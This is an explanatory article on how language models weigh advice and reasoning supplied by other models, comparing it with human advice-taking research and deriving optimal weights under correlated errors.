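# How language models weigh reasoning supplied by other models

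## When one model reads another's reasoning

A language model's answer depends on what it learned in training and on its context, which is all the text it has when it answers, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and the conversation so far. More and more of that text comes from other language models. A model that reviews a program may read another model's notes on why the program works, and a model that grades answers may read the reasoning behind them. The context then contains an answer to the question the model has to settle, often with an argument for it. Researchers study whether models give such material too much weight, too little, or about as much as its quality warrants.

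The *receiver* is the model that reads, and the *adviser* is the model, person or stated source whose output it reads. An adviser's *verdict* is the answer it recommends, its *rationale* is the reasoning it offers for that answer, and *advice* is anything it supplies, with or without reasons. Many experiments leave the rationale out. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed models six simulated peers who each name an option ("I go with (B)") without giving reasons. It is harder to remove the verdict and keep the rationale. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) includes a condition that drops the adviser's numerical position and forwards only its reasons, but reasons in ordinary prose can still reveal which side the adviser is on.

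Most rationales come from *chain of thought*, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Users once had to ask for this in the prompt, but reasoning models now do it by default. The steps help the model that writes them because each one becomes part of the context for the next, while for a model that receives them they are only more text to read. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) includes a chain in which a small model tries to recall who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. It puts the song on the wrong album and settles on the wrong woman. It then writes "Let me make sure", but repeats the name with some invented biography and never checks the answer.

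### Where it happens

In *draft and review*, one model writes a draft, and a second model reads it and gives the final answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this handoff with questions about retrieved passages and with database queries. The second model has its own evidence, such as the passages or the database layout, so it could in principle work out the answer and ignore the draft.

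In *debate*, several models answer separately, read one another's answers, and answer again. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), each model's prompt contains its own previous response, those of its peers, and an instruction to rederive the key steps before reading the peers' responses. A model cannot follow this instruction exactly, because the peers' responses are already in its context when it starts to write.

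A *model used as a judge* decides whether an answer it didn't write is correct. Tu and colleagues ran their judges twice, once with only the question and answer and once with the reasoning chain added. The judges reply only yes or no, so following the adviser means marking the adviser's answer correct.

An *adviser model* writes guidance for another model. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small open model to advise a larger one whose weights they cannot change. The small model writes advice for each input, the larger model answers, a scoring rule grades the answer, and reinforcement learning shifts the small model toward advice that led to good grades. In one version, the larger model drafts an answer first, then revises it after the adviser comments. On tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone and 76.8% with the trained adviser, but only 52.0%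 with the same adviser before training. The test set had just 25 problems, so the exact figures are unreliable. The drop suggests that a capable model does not simply ignore poor advice, though some of the drop may come from being asked to revise rather than from the advice itself.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) trains a small model to advise a larger one, using records of where the larger model failed and which strategy would have helped. The adviser learns to recommend the larger model's default strategy when no other strategy beat it. The larger model receives the advice at the end of its prompt and may follow or ignore it. Koyluoglu measures the benefit by running the same model on the same input with and without the advice. On a benchmark of financial research questions, the advice raised a commercial research agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%.

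Since April 2026, Anthropic has sold the reverse arrangement, in which a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one (*The advisor strategy*, 2026). The product's documentation, *Advisor tool*, says the adviser must be at least as capable as the model it advises. The working model chooses when to ask, and the adviser then reads the whole transcript. The system removes the adviser's chain of thought before returning the reply, so the working model receives only the recommendation and any reasons the adviser included in the advice text. Anthropic's suggested prompt for coding tells the working model to give the advice "serious weight" and to adapt when a step fails or a primary source contradicts it, so the developer partly determines how much the advice counts. Such advice is also often a plan or a warning without a verdict, which makes it harder to count how often the working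 model follows it than it would be with exam questions.

### Measuring how far advice moves an answer

For numerical answers psychology supplies a ready measure. In a *judge-advisor system*, the standard experiment on advice, a person gives a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and gives a final one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, define the *weight of advice* as the share of the distance that the person covers:

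weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and then settles on 110, they have moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it outright. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) rearrange the formula to show that it models the final estimate as a weighted average, here 0.25 × 140 + 0.75 × 100.

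The measure has several limitations. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It exceeds 1 when the final estimate overshoots the advice, and *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows the common practice of reducing such values to 1. That study also takes absolute values of both distances, so a final estimate of 90 in the example above would also score 0.25, even though the person moved away from the advice. Finally, an average weight may not describe any individual. People in these experiments typically average around 0.3, but Himmelstein and Budescu point out that many of them either ignore the advice or adopt it completely.

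Researchers can't measure how far an answer moves between options on a multiple-choice question, so they count changes of answer instead. Qu and colleagues define *harmful revision* as the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong, and *beneficial revision* as the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct. The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to forget when they appear side by side. Neither rate counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Gong and colleagues define a narrower event, *substitution*, in which the receiver would have answered correctly without the message but gives the adviser's specific wrong answer with it. They consider the receiver able to answer a question if it answers correctly in at least two of three runs without the message.

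The studies also differ in what they count as the receiver's first answer. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, that answer stays in the conversation, where the receiver can read it alongside the peers' answers. Most of Gong and colleagues' comparisons are between a run with the message and a separate run without it. A "changed" answer in these comparisons means that the two runs gave different answers, and the receiver had no earlier answer of its own to keep or revise.

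Whatever its design, a study has to ask the question again *without* advice, because some answers change even without it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 50 questions and then the same questions with new labels on the options. It got 39 right both times, but five correct answers had become wrong and five wrong ones had become correct. Repeating the original prompt word for word changed four answers.

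A model can change its answer simply because it is asked again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered those questions again under separate conditions. The copies changed 37% of their answers when given no information about the others and 47% when shown the others' verdicts. A study that ran only the second condition would have attributed all 47% to peer influence, yet more than half of the answers that changed in that condition also changed when the copy saw no peers. The 37% figure is specific to contested questions and to GPT-4o. On the same benchmark, the rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

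The wording of a request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Hao and colleagues found that a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of GPT-4o's answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. So the control should include the same invitation to revise as the condition with advice, and omit only the advice. Gong and colleagues ran a control of this kind, with equal numbers of calls in both branches. On database queries, GPT-4o mini went from right to wrong 17 times when it saw the draft and twice when it did not, so the draft caused most of these errors.

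### Following often and following well

Even a properly controlled count of answer changes doesn't show whether the receiver uses advice well. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the receiver gets 70 right without advice, the adviser gets 60 right, and both are right on 45. Then only the receiver is right on 25 questions, only the adviser on 15, and neither on 15. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They then disagree on 40 questions, and how well the receiver uses advice depends on how it answers those 40.

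| What the receiver does at the 40 disagreements | Times it follows | Harmful revisions | Beneficial revisions | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 65 |
| Always follows | 40 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Follows exactly when the adviser is right | 15 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| Follows 15 times at random | 15 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 66.2 |
| Follows 15 times, only when the adviser is wrong | 15 | 15 | 0 | 55 |

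(Fractions are averages over many repetitions.) The receivers in the last three rows all follow advice 15 times in 40, but their scores range from 55 to 85, so the average rate of following does not show whether a receiver uses advice well. They differ in *discrimination*, which means following correct advice more often than incorrect advice. The receiver that always follows advice makes harmful revisions to 25 of 70 initially correct answers (36%) and beneficial revisions to 15 of 30 initially wrong ones (50%). It ends with ten fewer correct answers even though its beneficial rate is higher, because the two rates have different denominators.

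*Overweighting* means moving further toward advice than its reliability justifies, and *underweighting* means not moving far enough. How far a receiver should move depends on how well it can identify which answer is right when it and the adviser disagree. If it can't do this at all, it should always keep its own answer, which is right in 25 of the disagreements, while the adviser's is right in only 15. Following the adviser even once is then overweighting. A receiver that can identify the right answer perfectly should follow the adviser in those 15 cases. If it follows in only five of them, it scores 75 and has underweighted the advice, even though it made no harmful revisions.

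*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance on AI advice as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. A person is over-reliant if their rate exceeds that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. The paper then calculates the best score possible at the person's actual rate. Applied to the coin-tosser above, with 85 as the ceiling, this method splits the loss of 20 questions into two parts. A receiver that follows 20 times could at best score 80, by taking all 15 good pieces of advice and five bad ones, so it loses five questions by following too often. It loses the other 15, from 80 down to 65, by failing to tell good advice from bad. (The paper divides both losses by the gap between the ceiling and the score of the better source alone, here 85 − 70.) With real questions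 the ceiling will usually be lower than 85, because nothing in the question or the advice may reveal who is right.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out an older usage that applies the words case by case, so that accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. On that usage the coin-tosser does both, and the labels don't show that its main problem is telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues' terms seem more useful to me for that reason, although the older ones are common in the literature.

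*Anchoring* differs from all of these. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) gives the classic definition, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman: exposure to an arbitrary initial value shifts later estimates toward it. Because the value must be arbitrary, one could test for anchoring in the 100-question case by replacing the adviser's answers with randomly drawn options and telling the receiver so. A receiver that had been weighing advice would stop following the displayed options. If it kept drifting toward them, it would be anchored on them, and its earlier following would look less like trust in the adviser.

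Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, builds the numerical version of this test. The model estimates a quantity after seeing a number that is 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributes the same number to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in another. A shift toward the number in the random condition is anchoring, and any additional shift in the reliable-source condition measures the model's response to the source. A model that knows the true value may reasonably ignore the number in both conditions.

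The receiver's prior knowledge can matter more than any other factor in such tests. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of zero on general-knowledge questions, meaning that the displayed number had no effect. On invented quantities the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the number. The paper acknowledges that this was arguably rational, despite looking like extreme anchoring, because the number was the only information in the prompt. The model had no estimate of its own that it could have underweighted.

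## How people weigh advice

Most of what researchers know about how people weigh advice comes from experiments using the judge-advisor system, which the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a study in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) as a typical example. Students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls, and received one other estimate of each date as advice. They earned 12 shekels, about $3.60, plus one shekel for every estimate that was more accurate than average.

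The advisers in such experiments are usually anonymous people whose answers the researchers collected beforehand. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that most of these people never meant to advise anyone. The advisers also give no reasons, so this research is mainly about how people respond to answers alone.

People in these experiments move toward the advice but stay closer to their own answer. Himmelstein and Budescu report that the mean weight of advice commonly falls between 0.2 and 0.3. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and puts the typical shift at about one third. The meta-analysis that supplied the formula for the weight of advice combines 346 results from 17,296 participants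 and finds a somewhat higher mean of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true mean may be lower, because the meta-analysis found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and because researchers usually score a move away from the advice as zero.

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how good the advice is. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will usually be more accurate than either estimate, so each person should give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5. *Egocentric discounting* means giving advice less weight than would make one's final judgment most accurate. People who discount advice this way still benefit from it. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, cite an experiment in which a single opinion from a randomly chosen fellow student reduced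 errors by about 20%.

Similar behavior appears outside advice experiments. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on five kinds of task, including games in which players can copy one another's choices. It found 45 studies in which people made too little use of what others knew and four in which they made too much. The count exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because for some tasks the review left out studies that could have detected discounting but did not mention it.

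People weigh advice partly by what they hear about the adviser. In the meta-analysis, the mean weight was 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. A bad description therefore lowered the weight only a little compared with no information. It is less clear whether people can recognize good advice without such a description. The actual accuracy of the advice could be determined for only 35% of the results in the meta-analysis, so its main model left accuracy out.

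According to the chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, participants in Soll and Mannes (2011), *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, estimated how many points basketball teams score per game, with advisers who were better at the task than they were, equally good or worse. Participants gave the better advisers the most weight, but still relied more on themselves than on those advisers.

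When people receive several opinions at once, they favor those that resemble their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky's participants estimated the dates of historical events and then read two, four or eight other estimates. They largely ignored the estimates furthest from their own first answer. Ignoring outliers can be a good policy, but outliers are the estimates far from the group's consensus, which may not be the ones far from one's own answer.

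People discount advice less when they choose between options than when they estimate a number. Kämmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants predicted whether a hypothetical stock would rise or fall, and relied on advisers more than the advisers' track records warranted. Many tests of language models use multiple-choice questions, so these choice tasks are a closer comparison than the better-known experiments on estimating dates and distances.

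### Declining, adopting and compromising

In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite, people rejected the advice completely in 25% to 60% of cases and adopted it completely in 2% to 13%. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model the response in two steps. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only a person who compromises goes on to the second step, which is to settle on a weight between 0 and 1. If *d* is the probability of declining, *a* the probability of adopting and *m* the average weight among those who compromise, then

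mean weight = a + (1 − d − a) × m

because declining contributes 0 and adopting contributes 1. Suppose that people decline 45% of the time, adopt 5% of the time, and otherwise compromise with an average weight of 0.5. The mean weight is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The people who compromise treat the advice as equal to their own estimate, and the mean is low only because so many others decline. A group in which everyone compromises with a weight of 0.3 would have the same mean.

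The full model separately estimates how a factor, such as the distance between the advice and the first estimate, affects each step. Himmelstein and Budescu applied it to an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals. Advice close to a person's own estimate received little weight mainly because people declined it at the first step. Accepting it would hardly have changed their answers. The general tendency to favor one's own estimate came mainly from the second step, so the people who compromised, unlike those in the example above, did not weigh the two estimates equally. In another data set, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from humans. In the model, this preference came from the first step, where people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's advice outright.

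### Advice on a game show

Students who stand to gain a few dollars may treat advice differently than they would if more were at stake. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a setting with higher stakes, the Norwegian television show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). A contestant estimates unusual quantities, such as how many meters a cow walks in 24 hours, and wins a round if their estimate is closer to the truth than the average estimate of viewers, who answer through an app. The prize can reach 100,000 kroner, or about $10,000. Three times per episode, contestants can ask for someone else's estimate and then revise their own: once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio, and once from viewers in their hometown, whose answers the show averages.

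Across five seasons, 49 contestants produced 144 usable weights with a mean of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.64). Contestants adopted the advice completely in 22% of cases and rejected it completely in 12%. Egocentric discounting is therefore not universal. The money alone does not explain this result, because the amount at stake in the final round, which averaged about a month's salary and varied widely, did not correlate with the weight contestants gave to advice.

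Unlike participants in the laboratory, contestants on the show also asked for the advice, answered in front of a large audience, and faced tasks on which nobody could claim much expertise. Their friends and the celebrities usually explained how they had arrived at an estimate, which makes the show one of the few sources of evidence about advice with reasons. The explanations probably do not account for the high weights, though, because the hometown advice was only an average and still received a mean weight of 0.61, compared with 0.53 for friends and family and 0.63 for celebrities. This comparison is imperfect, because an average of many people's answers would normally deserve more weight than one person's.

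Taking more advice did not make the contestants more accurate. Their final estimates were off by an average of 22% of the response scale. The average error would also have been 22% if they had ignored the advice, and 21% if they had always averaged it with their own estimates. Contestants and advisers were wrong in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases, so averaging their estimates rarely canceled the errors. The accuracy results on these tasks don't show that a weight of 0.58 was too high or too low.

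### Why people discount advice

One long-standing explanation for why people favor their own opinion over advice is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Yaniv and Milyavsky attribute this explanation to earlier work by Yaniv. The two estimates have equal standing to an outside observer, but the person deciding can recall evidence only for their own. If this is the whole explanation, showing the adviser's reasons should make people give more weight to good advice and less to advice with bad reasons.

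The explanation also implies that people should discount advice less when they lose access to their own reasons. Soll and Mannes tested this by removing the cues that participants had used for their first estimates. Trouche and colleagues report that the participants discounted the advice as much as before.

Trouche and colleagues tested whether people favor their own answers over advice because they remember the reasons for them, by secretly swapping the two. In the first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers beside another participant's and could revise. For one country, the number labeled as the other participant's was really their own earlier answer, and the number labeled as their own was one the researchers had substituted. Only 23% said afterwards that they had noticed. If remembered reasons explained the preference, those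 who missed the swap should have favored the supposed advice. In this and three further experiments, they instead favored the number labeled as their own.

Trouche and colleagues think it unlikely that people make up reasons for whatever they believe they said, because time pressure, which leaves less time to invent reasons, did not reduce discounting. Their experiments do not rule out Yaniv's explanation, however. People may have so little basis for guessing a country's life expectancy that they have few reasons to remember. And someone who reads "your answer was 76" can sensibly assume that they had a reason for it, even if they no longer recall it.

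The swap is also evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they anchor on their own first number. Participants had not seen the substituted number before, so they could not already have been anchored on it. Morin and colleagues add that people still discount advice when they make unrelated estimates between their first and final answers, which should weaken any anchor.

People might also discount advice because they think they are better judges than the adviser. If so, an adviser's reasons would help only to the extent that they changed the reader's opinion of the adviser's ability, and some discounting would remain even if both sides had equally good reasons. Soll and Mannes asked participants to rate themselves and their advisers. According to Trouche and colleagues, the participants overrated themselves, but they still discounted the advice after the analysis allowed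 for this. Inflated self-regard therefore seems to explain only part of the discounting.

The remaining explanation is caution. Advisers may be careless, hard to understand or self-interested, and a habit of discounting their advice limits the damage. *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* uses simulated populations of 1,000 agents to explore whether such a habit could evolve. Each agent makes 60 estimates and takes a weighted average of each one and another agent's advice, with the weight on its own estimate, *w*, fixed for life. More accurate agents have more offspring, which inherit their parent's *w* with occasional small mutations. After 100 generations, the population's average *w* shows which weighting has done well.

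With honest advisers of equal ability, the best *w* is 0.5. It rose above 0.5 when advisers occasionally gave an extreme answer in the wrong direction, and when their advice was noisier than the agents' own estimates. It also rose when every adviser was honest and equally able but agents differed in how strongly they expressed their confidence, so some misread how sure their advisers were.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The chapter reports that misleading advice in less than 1% of exchanges was enough to produce values of *w* between 0.7 and 0.8, which seems too large an effect. If misleading answers are four times as far from the truth as honest ones and make up 0.9% of advice, the *w* that minimizes squared error is only about 0.53. Unlike people, the agents also can't reject advice that looks implausible.

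The simulated advisers never give reasons, so the simulations alone can't predict how people respond to reasons. Trouche and colleagues, who also favor caution as an explanation, predict that a strong argument or good grounds for trusting the adviser should overcome that caution. An argument helps if the reader can check it without having to trust the adviser. Otherwise, caution should extend to the adviser's reasons as well as the verdict.

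A small experiment in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* shows that people are more cautious with an adviser who they are told might mislead them. Participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisers. The researchers described one as always honest and said that the other might sometimes steer them away from the right answer, but generated both advisers' advice in the same way. When participants rated advice as honest, they still gave it less weight if it came from the second adviser, with a mean of 0.48 compared with 0.67 for the first. Only 15 people contributed to that comparison. The advice was off by about 8 years on average and the participants' first answers by about 19, so even a weight of 0.67 was probably too low.

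Morin and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants followed their predecessors' advice more readily than they copied their predecessors' behavior. This is evidence against caution as an explanation, because people who are wary of manipulation should be more suspicious of deliberate advice than of behavior they merely observe. Morin and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for all the findings.

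### When advisers give reasons

Far fewer experiments have studied advice with reasons than bare estimates. Trouche and colleagues cite several in which people discounted advice less because they could exchange arguments with their advisers. This fits all three explanations, since arguments give people access to the adviser's reasons, can show that the adviser is competent, and can offer something to check. Conversation also lets each side ask questions, raise objections, and hear how confident the other sounds, and that confidence itself affects how people use advice.

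Other experiments use one-way advice and vary the kind of justification. Kämmer and colleagues describe two papers in which advice rested on either formal analysis or intuition. People generally preferred the analysis, and used intuitive advice only when they had strong grounds to think the intuition was sound. These comparisons do not show what happens when an adviser adds reasons to a bare verdict, because readers told that advice comes from formal analysis may learn how the adviser worked without seeing the steps.

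Løhre and Halkjelsvik found no clear evidence that contestants on the game show gave less weight to advisers who said they were guessing or going by gut feeling. The estimated effect was −0.13 (p = 0.27), which is compatible with either a moderate reduction or none. The tasks were also so odd that contestants may have assumed all the advisers were guessing, even those who didn't say so.

People may want reasons without a recommendation. In an experiment that Kämmer and colleagues summarize, participants said they preferred information about the options to a recommendation for or against one, probably because information helped them decide accurately while leaving the decision to them. This was a stated preference, however, and people don't necessarily make better use of information because they prefer it.

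An experiment to separate the three explanations would have to vary whether the reader can check the reasons. Suppose an adviser supports a correct estimate with a calculation that only some readers can verify. If people discount advice only because they don't know the adviser's reasons, both groups should give this estimate more weight than a bare one. If people discount advice out of caution, the added weight should come mainly from readers who can verify the calculation. If people discount advice because they think they are better judges, the calculation should add weight to the extent that it makes the adviser look competent, even to readers who can't follow it.

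### Differences between people and language models

Participants in judge-advisor experiments always give a first estimate, but language models often don't, as in most of Gong and colleagues' comparisons. Research on people suggests that a model can have something to defend even without a first estimate.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in various foods. One group estimated first and then saw five other people's answers. Another group saw six people's answers but only a letter in place of the food's name, so they couldn't form their own opinion. The second group was more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the first. The students who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases. In a second study, nobody gave a first estimate and the gap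 was almost the same, so knowing the food's name was enough to make people use the advice less well. A model's training might likewise bias it toward an answer it has never written down.

In Yaniv's explanation, people always have better access to their own reasons than to an adviser's, which favors their own opinion. A model can have better access to either. If a system passes on an adviser's full rationale but drops the receiving model's earlier reasoning from the context, the model can read only the adviser's reasons and, on Yaniv's explanation, should favor the adviser's opinion. If the system passes on only the adviser's verdict and keeps the model's own reasoning, the model is in the usual human position and should favor its own opinion. The same model could therefore appear deferential in one system and stubborn in another.

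Concern for reputation may also affect how people weigh advice. Kämmer and colleagues note that people may reject advice because relying on others could make them look incompetent. Løhre and Halkjelsvik suggest that game-show contestants may have accepted advice partly because rejecting it in public would seem ungrateful, and because following it let them share the blame for a mistake. A model has no reputation at stake when it answers. But these pressures work in opposite directions, so we cannot infer from their absence whether a model should take more or less advice than a person. A model trained on human writing might also imitate the resulting behavior without being under the same pressure.

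Training is probably the most important difference. People in an experiment have received advice all their lives, some of it careless or self-serving. Developers train language models to use what is in their context, by following its instructions and answering from its documents. In the evolutionary simulations, which concern people, agents whose success depended only on accuracy ended up with a default weight that suited the advice they usually received. If a model's training text is mostly reliable, training could similarly give the model a high default weight for anything in its context, including another model's mistaken reasoning.

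## How much weight advice and its reasons deserve

Giving advice a high default weight is a mistake only if the advice deserves less. The weight it deserves depends on how accurate the receiver and the adviser are, and on how often they make the same errors. These factors give a formula for the best weight when the advice is a numerical estimate, and a level of confidence when it is a choice between options. Both results start from the adviser's verdict alone, and the adviser's reasons then count as further evidence.

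### Numerical estimates

Suppose that neither the receiver nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low. Let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of the receiver's errors and *a* the spread of the adviser's, so that a larger spread means less accuracy. Let *c* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if the two nearly always err together. If the receiver gives the advice a weight of *w*, the expected squared error of its final estimate is

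(1 − w)²·s² + w²·a² + 2·w·(1 − w)·c·s·a

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which gives

best weight = (s² − c·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·c·s·a)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the weight that advice deserves when the receiver's and adviser's errors are independent. The weight is s² / (s² + a²), where s² is the receiver's mean squared error and a² is the adviser's. If the receiver's mean squared error is three times the adviser's, the advice deserves a weight of 0.75.

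If a receiver has s = 10, a worse adviser has a = 20, and their errors are independent, the best weight is 100/500, or 0.2. This weight reduces the typical error from 10 to about 8.9. If their errors instead have a correlation of c = 0.5, the numerator is 100 − 100 and the best weight is zero. The adviser's error then tends to equal the receiver's error plus unrelated noise, so the gap between the two estimates is only that noise and gives no information about the receiver's error. At higher correlations the weight is negative, because the adviser tends to exaggerate the receiver's error, and advice above the receiver's estimate suggests that the estimate is already too high.

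When the advice and the initial estimate are equally accurate, the best weight for the advice is 0.5, even if their errors are correlated, as long as the correlation is below 1. If the errors are independent, a weight of 0.39, the average in experiments on people, raises the squared error only about 5% above its minimum.

Giving advice any weight between zero and twice the best weight is better than ignoring it. If the receiver's typical error is s = 10, the adviser's is a = 20, and their errors are independent, the advice helps only if its weight is below 0.4. A receiver that averages the two estimates gives the advice a weight of 0.5, which raises its typical error from 10 to 11.2.

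In practice, a receiver has to guess how good its adviser is. Bednarik and Schultze work out what happens when it guesses wrong. A receiver that is exactly as accurate as its adviser, but believes the adviser's squared errors are three times its own, gives the advice a weight of 0.25. This still cuts its squared error by 37.5%, compared with 50% for the best weight. The receiver in the previous paragraph makes the opposite mistake. It treats a worse adviser as an equal and ends up less accurate than it would have been without advice.

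Language models' errors seem to be much more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds a mean error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern for Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The average errors of its 15 models correlate at 0.83, or at 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme items. Single answers would correlate less, because each contains random variation that the models don't share.

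If the correlation c between the adviser's and the receiver's errors is 0.65, the adviser deserves no weight once its errors are about one and a half times as large as the receiver's. Even an equally accurate adviser reduces the receiver's typical error by only 9%, compared with 29% if the errors were independent.

### Choosing between options

A receiver that chose option B can respond to advice for option A by becoming less confident in B, but it can't move 20% of the way to A. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the receiver should be. In one of the paper's prompts, a model chooses between two latitudes for a town called Ban Pa Sak. It picks B, then reads that another model with 70% accuracy picked A. The other model didn't exist, and the prompt gave no reasons for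 choosing A.

Suppose the receiver was 75% sure of B, and imagine 1,000 questions like this one. B is right on 750 of them, and the adviser wrongly says A on 30% of those, or 225. A is right on the other 250, and the adviser correctly says A on 70% of those, or 175. So the adviser says A 400 times, and B is right in 225 of them. The receiver's confidence in B should fall from 75% to 56.25%, but it should still answer B. With two options and independent errors, the receiver should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the receiver's confidence in its own answer.

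With ten options, suppose that the receiver spreads its remaining 25% evenly over the other nine, and that the adviser's errors are spread evenly too. Then the adviser says A in about 52 of the 1,000 cases:

- B is right in 25 of them. The adviser errs on 225 of the questions where B is right, and picks A on a ninth of those.
- A is right in 19.4 of them.
- Some third option is right in the remaining 7.4.

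Confidence in B should therefore fall to about 0.48. The only reason this is lower than with two options is that a third option might be right, since the odds of B against A are 9 to 7 in both cases.

How the receiver distributes its doubt can matter more than the number of options. If it had already narrowed the ten options down to A and B when the adviser chose A, its confidence in B should fall to 0.125, because the adviser would be very unlikely to choose A if B were right.

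These calculations also assume that the receiver is right 75% of the time when it is 75% sure. Models' raw probabilities often don't meet this assumption. Kumaran and colleagues had to rescale the probabilities of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, so heavily that a raw confidence of about 97% became 75%. They then compared models with the Bayesian standard and found that models react too strongly to advice that contradicts them.

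### When models share mistakes

Two models can share mistakes by failing on the same questions, or by giving the same wrong answer when both fail. Tieman and Markou (2026) measure these two kinds of overlap separately in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. The two kinds affect the ten-option example differently.

Suppose first that, when both models err, they pick the same wrong option 42% of the time instead of one time in nine. If B were wrong, the adviser would often also have chosen B. The adviser's choice of A therefore makes it less likely that both models are wrong, and confidence in B should be 0.51 instead of 0.48.

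Now suppose that the models also tend to fail on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for how often two models err together. If *p* and *q* are their error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

p·q + r·√(p·(1 − p)·q·(1 − q))

If the receiver gets 25% of questions wrong, the adviser gets 30% wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.38, both are wrong on about 15% of questions, twice the rate for independent errors. The adviser is then right on only 40% of the questions the receiver gets wrong, and on 80% of those the receiver gets right.

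| What the models share | Adviser says A: confidence in B | Adviser says A: confidence in A | Adviser says B: confidence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| The same wrong answer 42% of the time when both err | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| The same, and they tend to fail on the same questions | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

B is more likely than A in every row, so the receiver should keep its answer. Shared mistakes matter more when the adviser agrees. The chance that B is wrong is then nearly 10%, while a receiver that assumed independent errors would estimate it at below 2%.

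The 42% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, over 80% of which had ten options. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set of questions with four options each, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed on 60% of their joint errors, against one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. The rate can be higher still in a narrow field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

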